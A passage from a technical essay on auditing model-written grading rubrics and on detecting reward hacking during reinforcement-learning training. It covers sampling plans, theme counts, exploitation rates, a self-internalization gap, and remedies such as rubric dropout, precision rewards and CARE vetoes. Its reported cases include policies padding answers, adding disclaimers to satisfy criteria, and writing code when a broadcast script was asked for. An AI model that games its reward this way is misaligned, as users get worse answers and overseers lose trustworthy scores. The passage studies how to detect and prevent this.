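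But people have to read many rubrics to find out that the rates are 80% and 20%. Choi and colleagues calculated when this takes fewer human labels than checking a random sample. They tested 56 pairs of models on multiple-choice questions, with one model answering and the other judging. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed for only six pairs, and for none on a second benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have taken four times as many labels as checking a random sample. Since about four fifths of the answers were correct, a judge could approve nearly all of them and still look accurate.

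Their formula can also be applied to the rubric checks. The number of labels needed for direct review, divided by the number needed to calibrate the checks, is

$$\frac{p(1-p)(s-\alpha)^2}{\left[p\sqrt{s(1-s)}+(1-p)\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\right]^2} = \frac{0.09 \times 0.36}{0.16} = 0.20$$

Estimating the fault rate through these checks would therefore take about five times as much human reading as an ordinary random sample. This figure understates the extra work, because it leaves out the effort of running the checks and finding enough faulty rubrics to measure $s$.

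The flags are more useful for dividing the set into two groups. In this example, 31% of the flagged rubrics are faulty, compared with 2.7% of the rest. If people read equal numbers from each group and weight the results by group size, they need about 36% fewer readings than with a simple random sample. Reading a larger share of the flagged group helps because its results vary more. The method works even if the flags are badly calibrated, because people decide which rubrics are faulty.

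Xie and colleagues also had a person judge 100 responses to 50 prompts without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. After weighting by importance, the person and GPT-4o agreed on 90.9% of 600 criterion decisions. Most disagreements concerned qualities such as completeness and clarity. Both this check and Li and colleagues' check on 940 criteria provide evidence about the judge, not the rubrics.

### Why a mild skew passes individual review

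Suppose a generator often adds "Recommends consulting a professional" to its rubrics. The criterion is sensible for a question about chest pain and defensible for one about a tax form or a cracked wall. A reviewer reading the rubrics one at a time could approve nearly all of them. A policy trained on the whole set might still learn to send people to professionals when they only wanted an answer.

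If a criterion belongs in 8% of the rubrics and the generator puts it in 12%, a random sample of 300 will contain about 36 examples instead of 24. Chance alone would produce 36 or more only about 1% of the time, so a reviewer who knew to expect 24 would be suspicious. But no reviewer knows the right number, so none would notice that 36 reasonable-looking criteria are too many. Training on 130,000 rubrics would include about 5,200 extra criteria that all reward the same behavior.

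Tests for this kind of skew compare many rubrics at once. OpenAI did something similar with the creature words in ChatGPT, comparing the scores of outputs with and without them.

### Counting themes

People should first read a few hundred criteria and agree on a list of themes, such as length, caution, citations, politeness or recommending a professional. A developer can then have a model label every criterion by theme, and use a script to calculate the share of rubrics that include each theme and the theme's share of the total weight. A theme that appears in 5% of rubrics may still have a large effect if it usually carries the highest weight.

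The totals are more informative when the developer breaks them down by topic, prompt source and generator version. If the share of rubrics that reward citations doubles after a change to the instructions, the developer should find out why. If a criterion about safety warnings is as common in rubrics for poetry as in those for medicine, the generator is probably adding it whether or not the prompt calls for it.

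Counting the whole set removes sampling error but not labeling errors. Suppose the labeling model finds a theme in 12% of rubrics, and a human check shows that it detects 90% of true cases and wrongly finds the theme in 5% of the others. The corrected share is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 8.2%. People should check the labels separately for each source, because the labeling model may misread one source's wording more often than another's.

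Testing many themes will also produce false alarms. With 200 themes and the usual 5% threshold, about ten will appear to differ by chance. A developer can look for themes that differ in one half of the prompts and then test only those themes in the other half.

### Comparing with a second generator

Theme counts need something to compare them with. One option is to have an unrelated model write rubrics for the same prompts, using the same instructions and source material. To detect a theme at 12% in one set and 8% in the other, the number of rubrics needed from each generator is about

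$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.12(0.88)+0.08(0.92)]}{(0.12-0.08)^2} \approx 880$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference, at 80%. The formula assumes independent samples. Rubrics for the same prompt usually resemble each other, so testing both generators on the same prompts usually requires fewer prompts. If both generators include the theme for 6% of prompts, only the first includes it for another 6%, and only the second for another 2%, about 390 prompts are enough.

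At two cents per rubric, 880 rubrics cost about $18, so there is little reason not to use a larger sample. With 10,000 rubrics from each generator, the test could detect differences of about 1.2 percentage points for a theme that appears in about 10% of rubrics. Detecting the original four-point difference would take only about 2,300 rubrics per generator, even with a much stricter threshold to account for testing 200 themes.

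Different models write different criteria. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) gave five models the same descriptions of four writing tasks and asked for general criteria for each. For summaries of biomedical papers, all of GPT-4o's distinct criteria matched one that people had used, compared with 33% of Qwen2.5's. When the models also saw examples, the figures were 60% for GPT-4o and 75% for Qwen2.5. Each percentage is based on only a few criteria, but the reversal is a good reason to keep the instructions and examples identical when comparing models. A developer who wants to test the instructions should keep the model fixed and change the instructions.

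A difference between the two generators doesn't show which one is right. The first may add too many safety warnings, or the second too few. Finding no difference doesn't prove balance either, because both may have the same skew. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes the faults of model-written rubrics as systematic and cites a case where plainly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%.

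A third comparison is with human-written rubrics for some of the prompts. *GenRubric* (2026) uses 700 prompts with expert rubrics in medicine, finance, law and research, and checks whether the generated and expert rubrics rank the same responses in a similar order. Comparing rankings is better than comparing wording, because differently worded rubrics can reward the same things. But the rankings can agree well overall even when the generated rubrics consistently give one small preference too much weight, so the developer still needs the theme counts.

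A reviewer can test whether a disagreement matters by changing a response and scoring both versions. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) does this with generated and expert rubrics for HealthBench. Changes that lowered a response's score under one rubric also lowered it under the other, but increases did not reliably carry over. This is worrying because reinforcement learning favors changes that raise the score. For the professional-advice theme, a reviewer could add such advice to 50 responses and see whether their scores also rise under the expert rubrics.

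### Changing one detail in the prompt

Some skews depend on who or what the prompt is about. To find them, a developer can change only a name, country or political side in the prompt, generate new rubrics and compare them with the originals. For example, the prompt could ask for a speech supporting a tax cut, first for a Democratic candidate and then for a Republican one. The generator is treating the parties differently if its rubrics require the speech to acknowledge objections more often for one party than for the other.

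A single pair of rubrics proves little, since a generator can write different rubrics for the same prompt. The developer should generate several rubrics for each version of the prompt to see how much they vary when the prompt stays the same. Suppose 200 prompt pairs produce 60 cases where only one version's rubric requires the speech to acknowledge objections. If party made no difference, each party's version should account for about 30 of them. A split of 42 to 18 or more uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time.

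Some differences in the criteria are legitimate. Changing the country should change the legal criteria for a question about a rental deposit and the emergency number for a medical question, but changing the tenant's name from Emily to Fatima should not change the legal criteria. People therefore need to read the criteria that differ, preferably with the name or party hidden. This test also finds only skews that someone thought to look for.

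### A plan for 130,000 rubrics and 400 hours

Suppose the developer has 65 topics of about 2,000 prompts each and 400 hours of reviewers' time. Reading every rubric at the quick pace used earlier would take about 10,800 hours. Here, reviewers spend ten minutes on each rubric, about twice as long as at that pace.

| Work | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Define faults, practice on examples and set the stopping rules | | 20 |
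| Read the main sample | 20 rubrics from each topic, 1,300 in all | 217 |
| Read rubrics with planted faults, mixed into the main sample | 120 rubrics | 20 |
| Read part of the main sample a second time | 240 rubrics | 40 |
| Settle disagreements | up to 60 rubrics | 10 |
| Write requirements before seeing the rubrics | 40 prompts, 45 minutes each | 30 |
| Investigate differences found by the bulk tests | 240 rubrics | 40 |
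| Keep in reserve for extra draws | up to 138 rubrics | 23 |
| **Total** | | **400** |

At $100 an hour, the reviewers would cost $40,000. At two cents per call, the bulk tests would cost $3,400 in total. Labeling the themes in all 130,000 rubrics would cost $2,600, and generating and labeling 10,000 rubrics from a second model and 10,000 from changed prompts would cost $400 per set.

Reviewers should run the bulk tests before drawing the main sample, because the tests may reveal groups worth sampling separately. If theme counts differ sharply between two prompt sources, the main sample should include enough rubrics from both in every affected topic. If the generator changed halfway through, reviewers can draw ten rubrics from each version within a topic.

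The developer could adopt these stopping rules before the reading starts:

- **Whole set:** Do not train if reviewers confirm three or more serious faults in the main sample. If they notice half of such faults, a set with a 1% rate passes only 4% of the time, while one with a 0.1% rate passes 97% of the time.
- **One topic:** If two of a topic's 20 rubrics share a fault that is rare elsewhere, read 40 more from that topic. With a quarter of the topic skewed and half of the skewed rubrics noticed, this happens 73% of the time. If reviewers notice the fault in only 1% of rubrics, it happens by chance in about one of the 65 topics.
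- **Dangerous advice:** If any rubric rewards it, hold back the whole topic until reviewers have found the cause.
- **Bulk tests:** If a theme differs by three points or more, have people read the extra criteria without knowing which generator wrote them. If they judge most of them unnecessary, change the instructions and regenerate the affected rubrics.

If the planted faults show that reviewers notice fewer than half of the serious faults, the developer should recalculate the passing rates before accepting the set. The developer should also draw a new random sample after regenerating rubrics, because checking only the ones that failed would show only that those were repaired.

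Suppose the reviewers find half of the planted faults, confirming a sensitivity of 50%, and no other serious faults. The upper limit on the share of seriously faulty rubrics is then about 0.46%, or 600 in the whole set. If a topic has 100 skewed rubrics instead of 500, reviewers will miss them all about 60% of the time. A developer who can't accept that risk for medicine could move 100 readings there from the low-stakes topics. This would raise the medical sample from 20 to 120 and cut the chance of missing all 100 skewed rubrics to about 5%.

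## Watching training for rubrics that reward the wrong thing

A rubric set can pass an audit and still contain hundreds of faulty rubrics. Training then shows which faults matter, because the policy learns to write whatever scores well. The reward can rise without the responses improving, either because the judge credits criteria that the responses don't meet or because it correctly applies rubrics that reward the wrong things. Replacing the judge helps only with the first problem, so a developer needs to know which one it has.

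Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) for each subject. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses but never contributed to the reward. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical and 76% of science verdicts, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

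### Credit for criteria that responses don't meet

Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded responses to the same 300 test prompts. They looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected. They call this the *exploitation rate*:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_t} w_c\, J_c}{\sum_{c \in C_t} w_c}$$

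Here $C_t$ is the set of criteria, across all the test prompts, that the training judge credits at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous one. Criterion $c$ has weight $w_c$, and $J_c$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 3. The rate is then 3/10, or 30%.

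| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly credited weight was for criteria that the panel thought the responses had failed, yet the training reward kept rising. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%. The exploitation rate also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points in larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

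The strong judge's 15–21% is harder to interpret. Newly credited criteria are often borderline, and judges err more on those, so the rate is well above the roughly 5% of all medical criteria that this judge wrongly credited in the test before training. The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with human experts on other responses, using a score that weighted passes and fails equally. The panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100, and the strong training judge scored about 80. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds because all three panel models must agree, but some of the strong judge's apparent errors may be the panel's. The rise in the exploitation rate under the weak judge is better evidence of exploitation than the level of the rate under either judge.

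The wrongly credited criteria, 53,447 in all, fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge credited something the response only implied, or a claim without its required explanation.
- In 29%, the response covered the right topic or a related idea but not the specific point.

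The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. In the largest subgroup, a third of all cases, the response met one required part of a criterion and missed another. Splitting these compound criteria, which RIFT calls non-atomic, before training should prevent some of these errors.

A developer can also test a judge without a panel by deleting the required evidence from a response and checking whether the judge still credits the criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses this test and calls the unearned reward "vacuous credit".

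### The self-internalization gap

Even if each panel model grades a whole rubric in one call, 300 responses take 900 calls at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a second measurement, the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy.

At each checkpoint, the policy sees the rubric in its instructions and writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts. The developer then calculates how probable those responses are under the same policy, with and without the rubric in view:

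$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{|D|\,K}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{i,j}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{i,j})\right]$$

$|D|$ is the number of prompts, $K$ is the number of responses to each, and $o_{i,j}$ is one response. The two $\ell$ terms are the response's average log-probability per token (roughly, per word), first given the prompt alone and then given the prompt plus the rubric. If the averages are −1.3 and −0.9, the gap is −0.4. As the policy learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric, the gap moves toward zero.

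In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. Two measures that both rise for most of a run can easily correlate highly, so the turning points are more convincing. With the weak judge, the gap and the panel's score both peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of each other. The training reward was highest at or near the end, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. In the medical runs with three sizes of policy, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when choosing by training reward.

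Longer responses don't explain the result. In medicine, responses grew more with the weak judge (to 4.1 times their original length) than with the strong one (2.8 times), yet the gap stalled with the weak judge.

The gap can't show whether satisfying the rubric makes a response good, because it compares the policy with responses written to satisfy the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until training ended, which looked like a reason to continue.

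### Better rubric scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared that run's final policy with the original model. When the panel graded with the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models graded without them, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated both sets of responses from 1 to 7:

| Quality, rated without the rubric | Original model | Trained policy |
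|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points and conciseness fell by 2.91. With the strong judge, the medical policy's overall rating fell about half as much as with the weak judge, and the science policy's fell about a fifth as much. But even the best run, science with the strong judge, beat its original model only 37.6% of the time.

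A possible reason is that the rubrics gave most of their weight to things a response could add. A model sorted the criteria in 500 rubrics by what they asked the judge to check. Presence-based criteria, such as naming a symptom or adding a disclaimer, held 90.2% of the weight, while absence-based criteria, which require a response to be correct or to avoid something, held 8.6%. During training, responses went from meeting 27.6% of the presence-based criteria to meeting 42.5%, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the absence-based ones. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can add those to almost any medical answer. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

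Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this link is correlational. When they compared checkpoints on the same prompt, responses that met more presence-based criteria were longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The share of claims that were false was not related to how many of these criteria a response met. The researchers didn't retrain with a different balance of criteria, and they ran each setting only once.

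*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum instead. It reports training a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics and grading it on two groups of HealthBench criteria. The policy's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria written for each case, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a held-out group that reflects a consensus among physicians. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever," the policy wrote 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

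The researchers then kept the criteria word for word and changed how they turned the verdicts into a reward. Requiring groups of criteria to be met together raised the consensus score from 26.0 to 34.9, and giving one rating for the whole rubric raised it to 36.7. Shortening the responses by 42% barely helped (27.1), and changing the weights didn't help (25.3). Summing the verdicts therefore accounts for nearly 40% of the loss in medicine. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered much less of the loss.

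A test on the untrained model's answers shows why the sum matters. Adding the name of a relevant item without any analysis raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about the same change as an ordinary paraphrase made. A reviewer can run this test before training.

### Whether to trust graders without a rubric

The graders who worked without rubrics still had criteria, and the wording of those criteria accounts for part of the reversal. Their instructions named five qualities, including conciseness, and emphasized factual errors. The scale for correctness counts false claims, so a response three times as long gets a lower rating even if the same share of its claims is false. The instructions also state that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer.

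*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the wording of the grading instructions matters. Ryu and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with a newer training judge and the same grading instructions, and the policy trained on the standard reward beat the original model only 3.1% of the time. They then regraded several other trained policies using instructions from Rezaei and colleagues. One policy's win rate rose from 20.7% to 88.6%, and another's from 14.3% to 65.2%. They present the second set of grades as evidence that their own method is robust, which it is, but the change in grades also shows that a win rate means little unless the reader knows the grading instructions. They didn't regrade the policy trained on the standard reward, so it isn't clear whether it would still lose to the original model under the other instructions.

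Graders can also disagree. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two grader models compared answers from the trained and untrained models without using rubrics. In science, one grader preferred the untrained model 90.3% of the time and the other 1.2%. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine and almost always preferred the trained one in creative writing.

In medicine, the results on the held-out physician criteria agree with the judgments of graders who worked without rubrics. These results are the best evidence that the damage there is real, and the evidence is weaker in other fields. Comparing responses without the rubric is a good way to detect problems because it can reveal faults that no criterion covers, but it shouldn't be the only basis for deciding whether a policy is better. People who know the subject should also compare some of the responses without knowing which model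 wrote them. Fifty pairs are enough to establish a preference if they choose one model as often as 78% of the time, and the comparisons take about eight hours at ten minutes a pair.

### Adding penalties for errors and padding

The obvious fix for a rubric that rewards only additions is to add penalties. Ryu and colleagues tested several versions of this fix on RubricHub's medical prompts. A win here means that GPT-5.4, grading without a rubric, preferred the trained policy to the original.

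| Reward | Rubric score | Win rate | Characters per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Standard weighted sum | 35.7 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added, against padding and errors | 37.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| New criteria written during training | 38.7 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| A model's overall preference | 27.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
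| Rubric score combined with precision | 32.5 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Penalties inside the weighted sum hardly helped. A rubric in this set has about 26 criteria, so two more are easily outweighed.

The last method calculates *precision*, the share of a response's sentences that are both factually correct and necessary. It combines precision $P$ with the rubric score $R$:

$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

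With $\beta = 1$, a response that meets 80% of the rubric with 20% precision gets 0.32, and one that meets 60% with 60% precision gets 0.60. The standard reward would rank them the other way round. The method won 74.1% of comparisons on HealthBench, against 7.1% for the standard reward. Its advantage over the original model was smaller on science prompts, at 61.5%.

These win rates come from the instructions that emphasize correctness and brevity, which are almost exactly what precision rewards. The method also makes missing criteria more harmful, because a sentence counts as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion in the rubric. In the pregnancy example, the rubric doesn't mention calling an ambulance if the symptoms get worse. Giving that advice earns a response nothing under the standard reward, but lowers its precision under this one. A developer should therefore put more effort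 into finding omissions in the rubric before adopting the method.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't earn a reward every time. The method scores all responses in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria and always keeps at least three. It needs no extra calls to the judge.

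To measure the effect, they had the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the policies on benchmarks they hadn't trained on. In the ordinary medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. These are the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
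|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. At 60% dropout, the medical score late in training was slightly worse than with no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything important. Dropping similarly worded criteria together added another 0.8 to 2.8 points, because near-duplicates of a dropped criterion could no longer reward the same trick.

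Most of these results come from single runs, and the one repeated setting showed a gain in only one of its two runs. For the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine, 50% dropout scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 for no dropout. The gains in science are large enough to take more seriously.

Dropout doesn't fix a skewed generator. If 90% of a rubric's weight rewards additions, a random half of the rubric will usually be skewed the same way. In the earlier example of four tied responses, dropping the skewed criterion half the time leaves no update on those steps, but the criterion has its full effect on the others, so the policy would still learn the habit, but more slowly. The stronger judge also graded with rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether dropout would reverse the preference for the original model.

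### Rewriting rubrics during training

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the criteria that a policy exploits. For each prompt, a model compares the policy's highest-scoring response with a trusted one that GPT-4.1 wrote beforehand. If the policy has exploited a criterion, the model rewrites that criterion or adds a veto that reduces the reward to zero. Otherwise, the model uses the most important difference between the responses to make the rubric more demanding.

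In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, and the rubric required only that the response be a script. The policy wrote Python code. The system then added a veto requiring a broadcast script.

With fixed rubrics, the policy's win rate against GPT-4.1's responses peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding two general criteria against reward hacking delayed the decline until about step 220. With CARE, the win rate had reached 47% and was still rising when training ended at step 300. The trusted response seems essential, since people agreed with 99.1% of the system's decisions about exploitation when it had one and 67.1% when it didn't. This may help explain why criteria written from the policy's own responses did so little in Ryu and colleagues' comparison.

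The veto also matters, because every benchmark score fell when the researchers averaged these constraints with the other criteria instead. But a mistaken veto gives good responses no reward, and it takes effect before anyone has read it. Shan and Shao warn that updating rubrics and policy together can create feedback loops and make the criteria drift. People should at least read a daily sample of new vetoes, starting with those that affect the most responses.

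### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Returning to an earlier checkpoint can work better than dropout if the policy improved before it got worse. In the science run without dropout, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% around step 200 to about 46% at step 600. With dropout, it finished near 53%. Keeping the policy from step 200 would have been much better than using either final policy. The developer has to find that point with an independent judge or the self-internalization gap, because the training reward won't show it.

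There may be no good checkpoint to return to, though. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its medical runs, the score on the physicians' consensus criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, so the last good version was close to the untrained model. The developer also has to change the reward before continuing from an earlier checkpoint, because the same rubrics will tend to bring the fault back.

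### Regenerating the affected rubrics

If the generator's instructions caused the fault, the developer should correct them and regenerate every rubric written from them, including those that look fine. Regenerating 2,000 rubrics at two cents each costs $40. Repairing rubrics before training, as *RubricArmor* does, complements the repairs made during training, which often leave the original defects in place.

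No experiment described here regenerated part of a rubric set halfway through training and measured whether the policy lost a habit the old rubrics had rewarded. Indirect evidence suggests restarting from a checkpoint saved before the habit appeared. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, mixing in correct rewards usually restored accuracy, but the policy kept using the rewarded word. A new rubric set that only stops rewarding a habit may not remove it either. If restarting costs too much, the developer can add a temporary penalty for the habit and check that the policy doesn't overcorrect.

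### Records that connect a behavior to its rubrics

Regenerating the right group requires knowing which rubrics rewarded the behavior, which is difficult to reconstruct later, especially if the rubrics changed during training. With CARE, a revised rubric affects the policy only when its prompt comes up again, which takes about 94 steps.

| Record | What it lets a developer find |
|---|---|
| Generator model, version and settings | Rubrics from the same generator |
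| Exact instructions, with a version number | Rubrics written under a faulty line |
| Reference answers, search results or example responses | Criteria that came from a bad source |
| Rubric identifier and version for each update | The exact text that produced a reward |
| Judge version and its verdict on each criterion | Whether the criterion or the verdict was wrong |
| Criteria dropped at that step | Which verdicts counted toward the reward |
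| Sampled responses and saved checkpoints | When the behavior began, and where to restart |

The verdicts take up little space. With 130,000 prompts, eight responses to each and 26 criteria per rubric, one pass through the data produces about 27 million verdicts, or 27 megabytes at one byte each. Yang and colleagues' dropout code uses the prompt's identifier and the step number to choose which criteria to drop, so a developer who has both can work out the dropped criteria later. Wang and colleagues' detection agent also needs the saved responses and rubrics to estimate when reward hacking began.

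Suppose the policy now recommends seeing a professional too often. The developer can search the logs for groups in which some responses did this and others didn't. For each criterion, the developer takes the pass rate of the responses that made the recommendation, subtracts the pass rate of those that didn't, and multiplies the result by the criterion's share of the weight. If a criterion has 10% of the weight, and 95% of the responses with the recommendation pass it but only 5% of those without it do, the criterion accounts for 0.09 of the difference in reward. Averaging these figures separately for each generator and instruction version may show that a single change to the generator or instructions is responsible.

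Responses with the habit may also differ in other ways, so this comparison can only suggest which criteria reward it. To confirm the cause, the developer can train two small policies from the same checkpoint, one with the suspected criteria and one without, and count how often each shows the habit. OpenAI compared responses in a similar way for its creature words, but only after the habit had spread. A developer with these records could compare responses at every checkpoint for any habit it already suspects.
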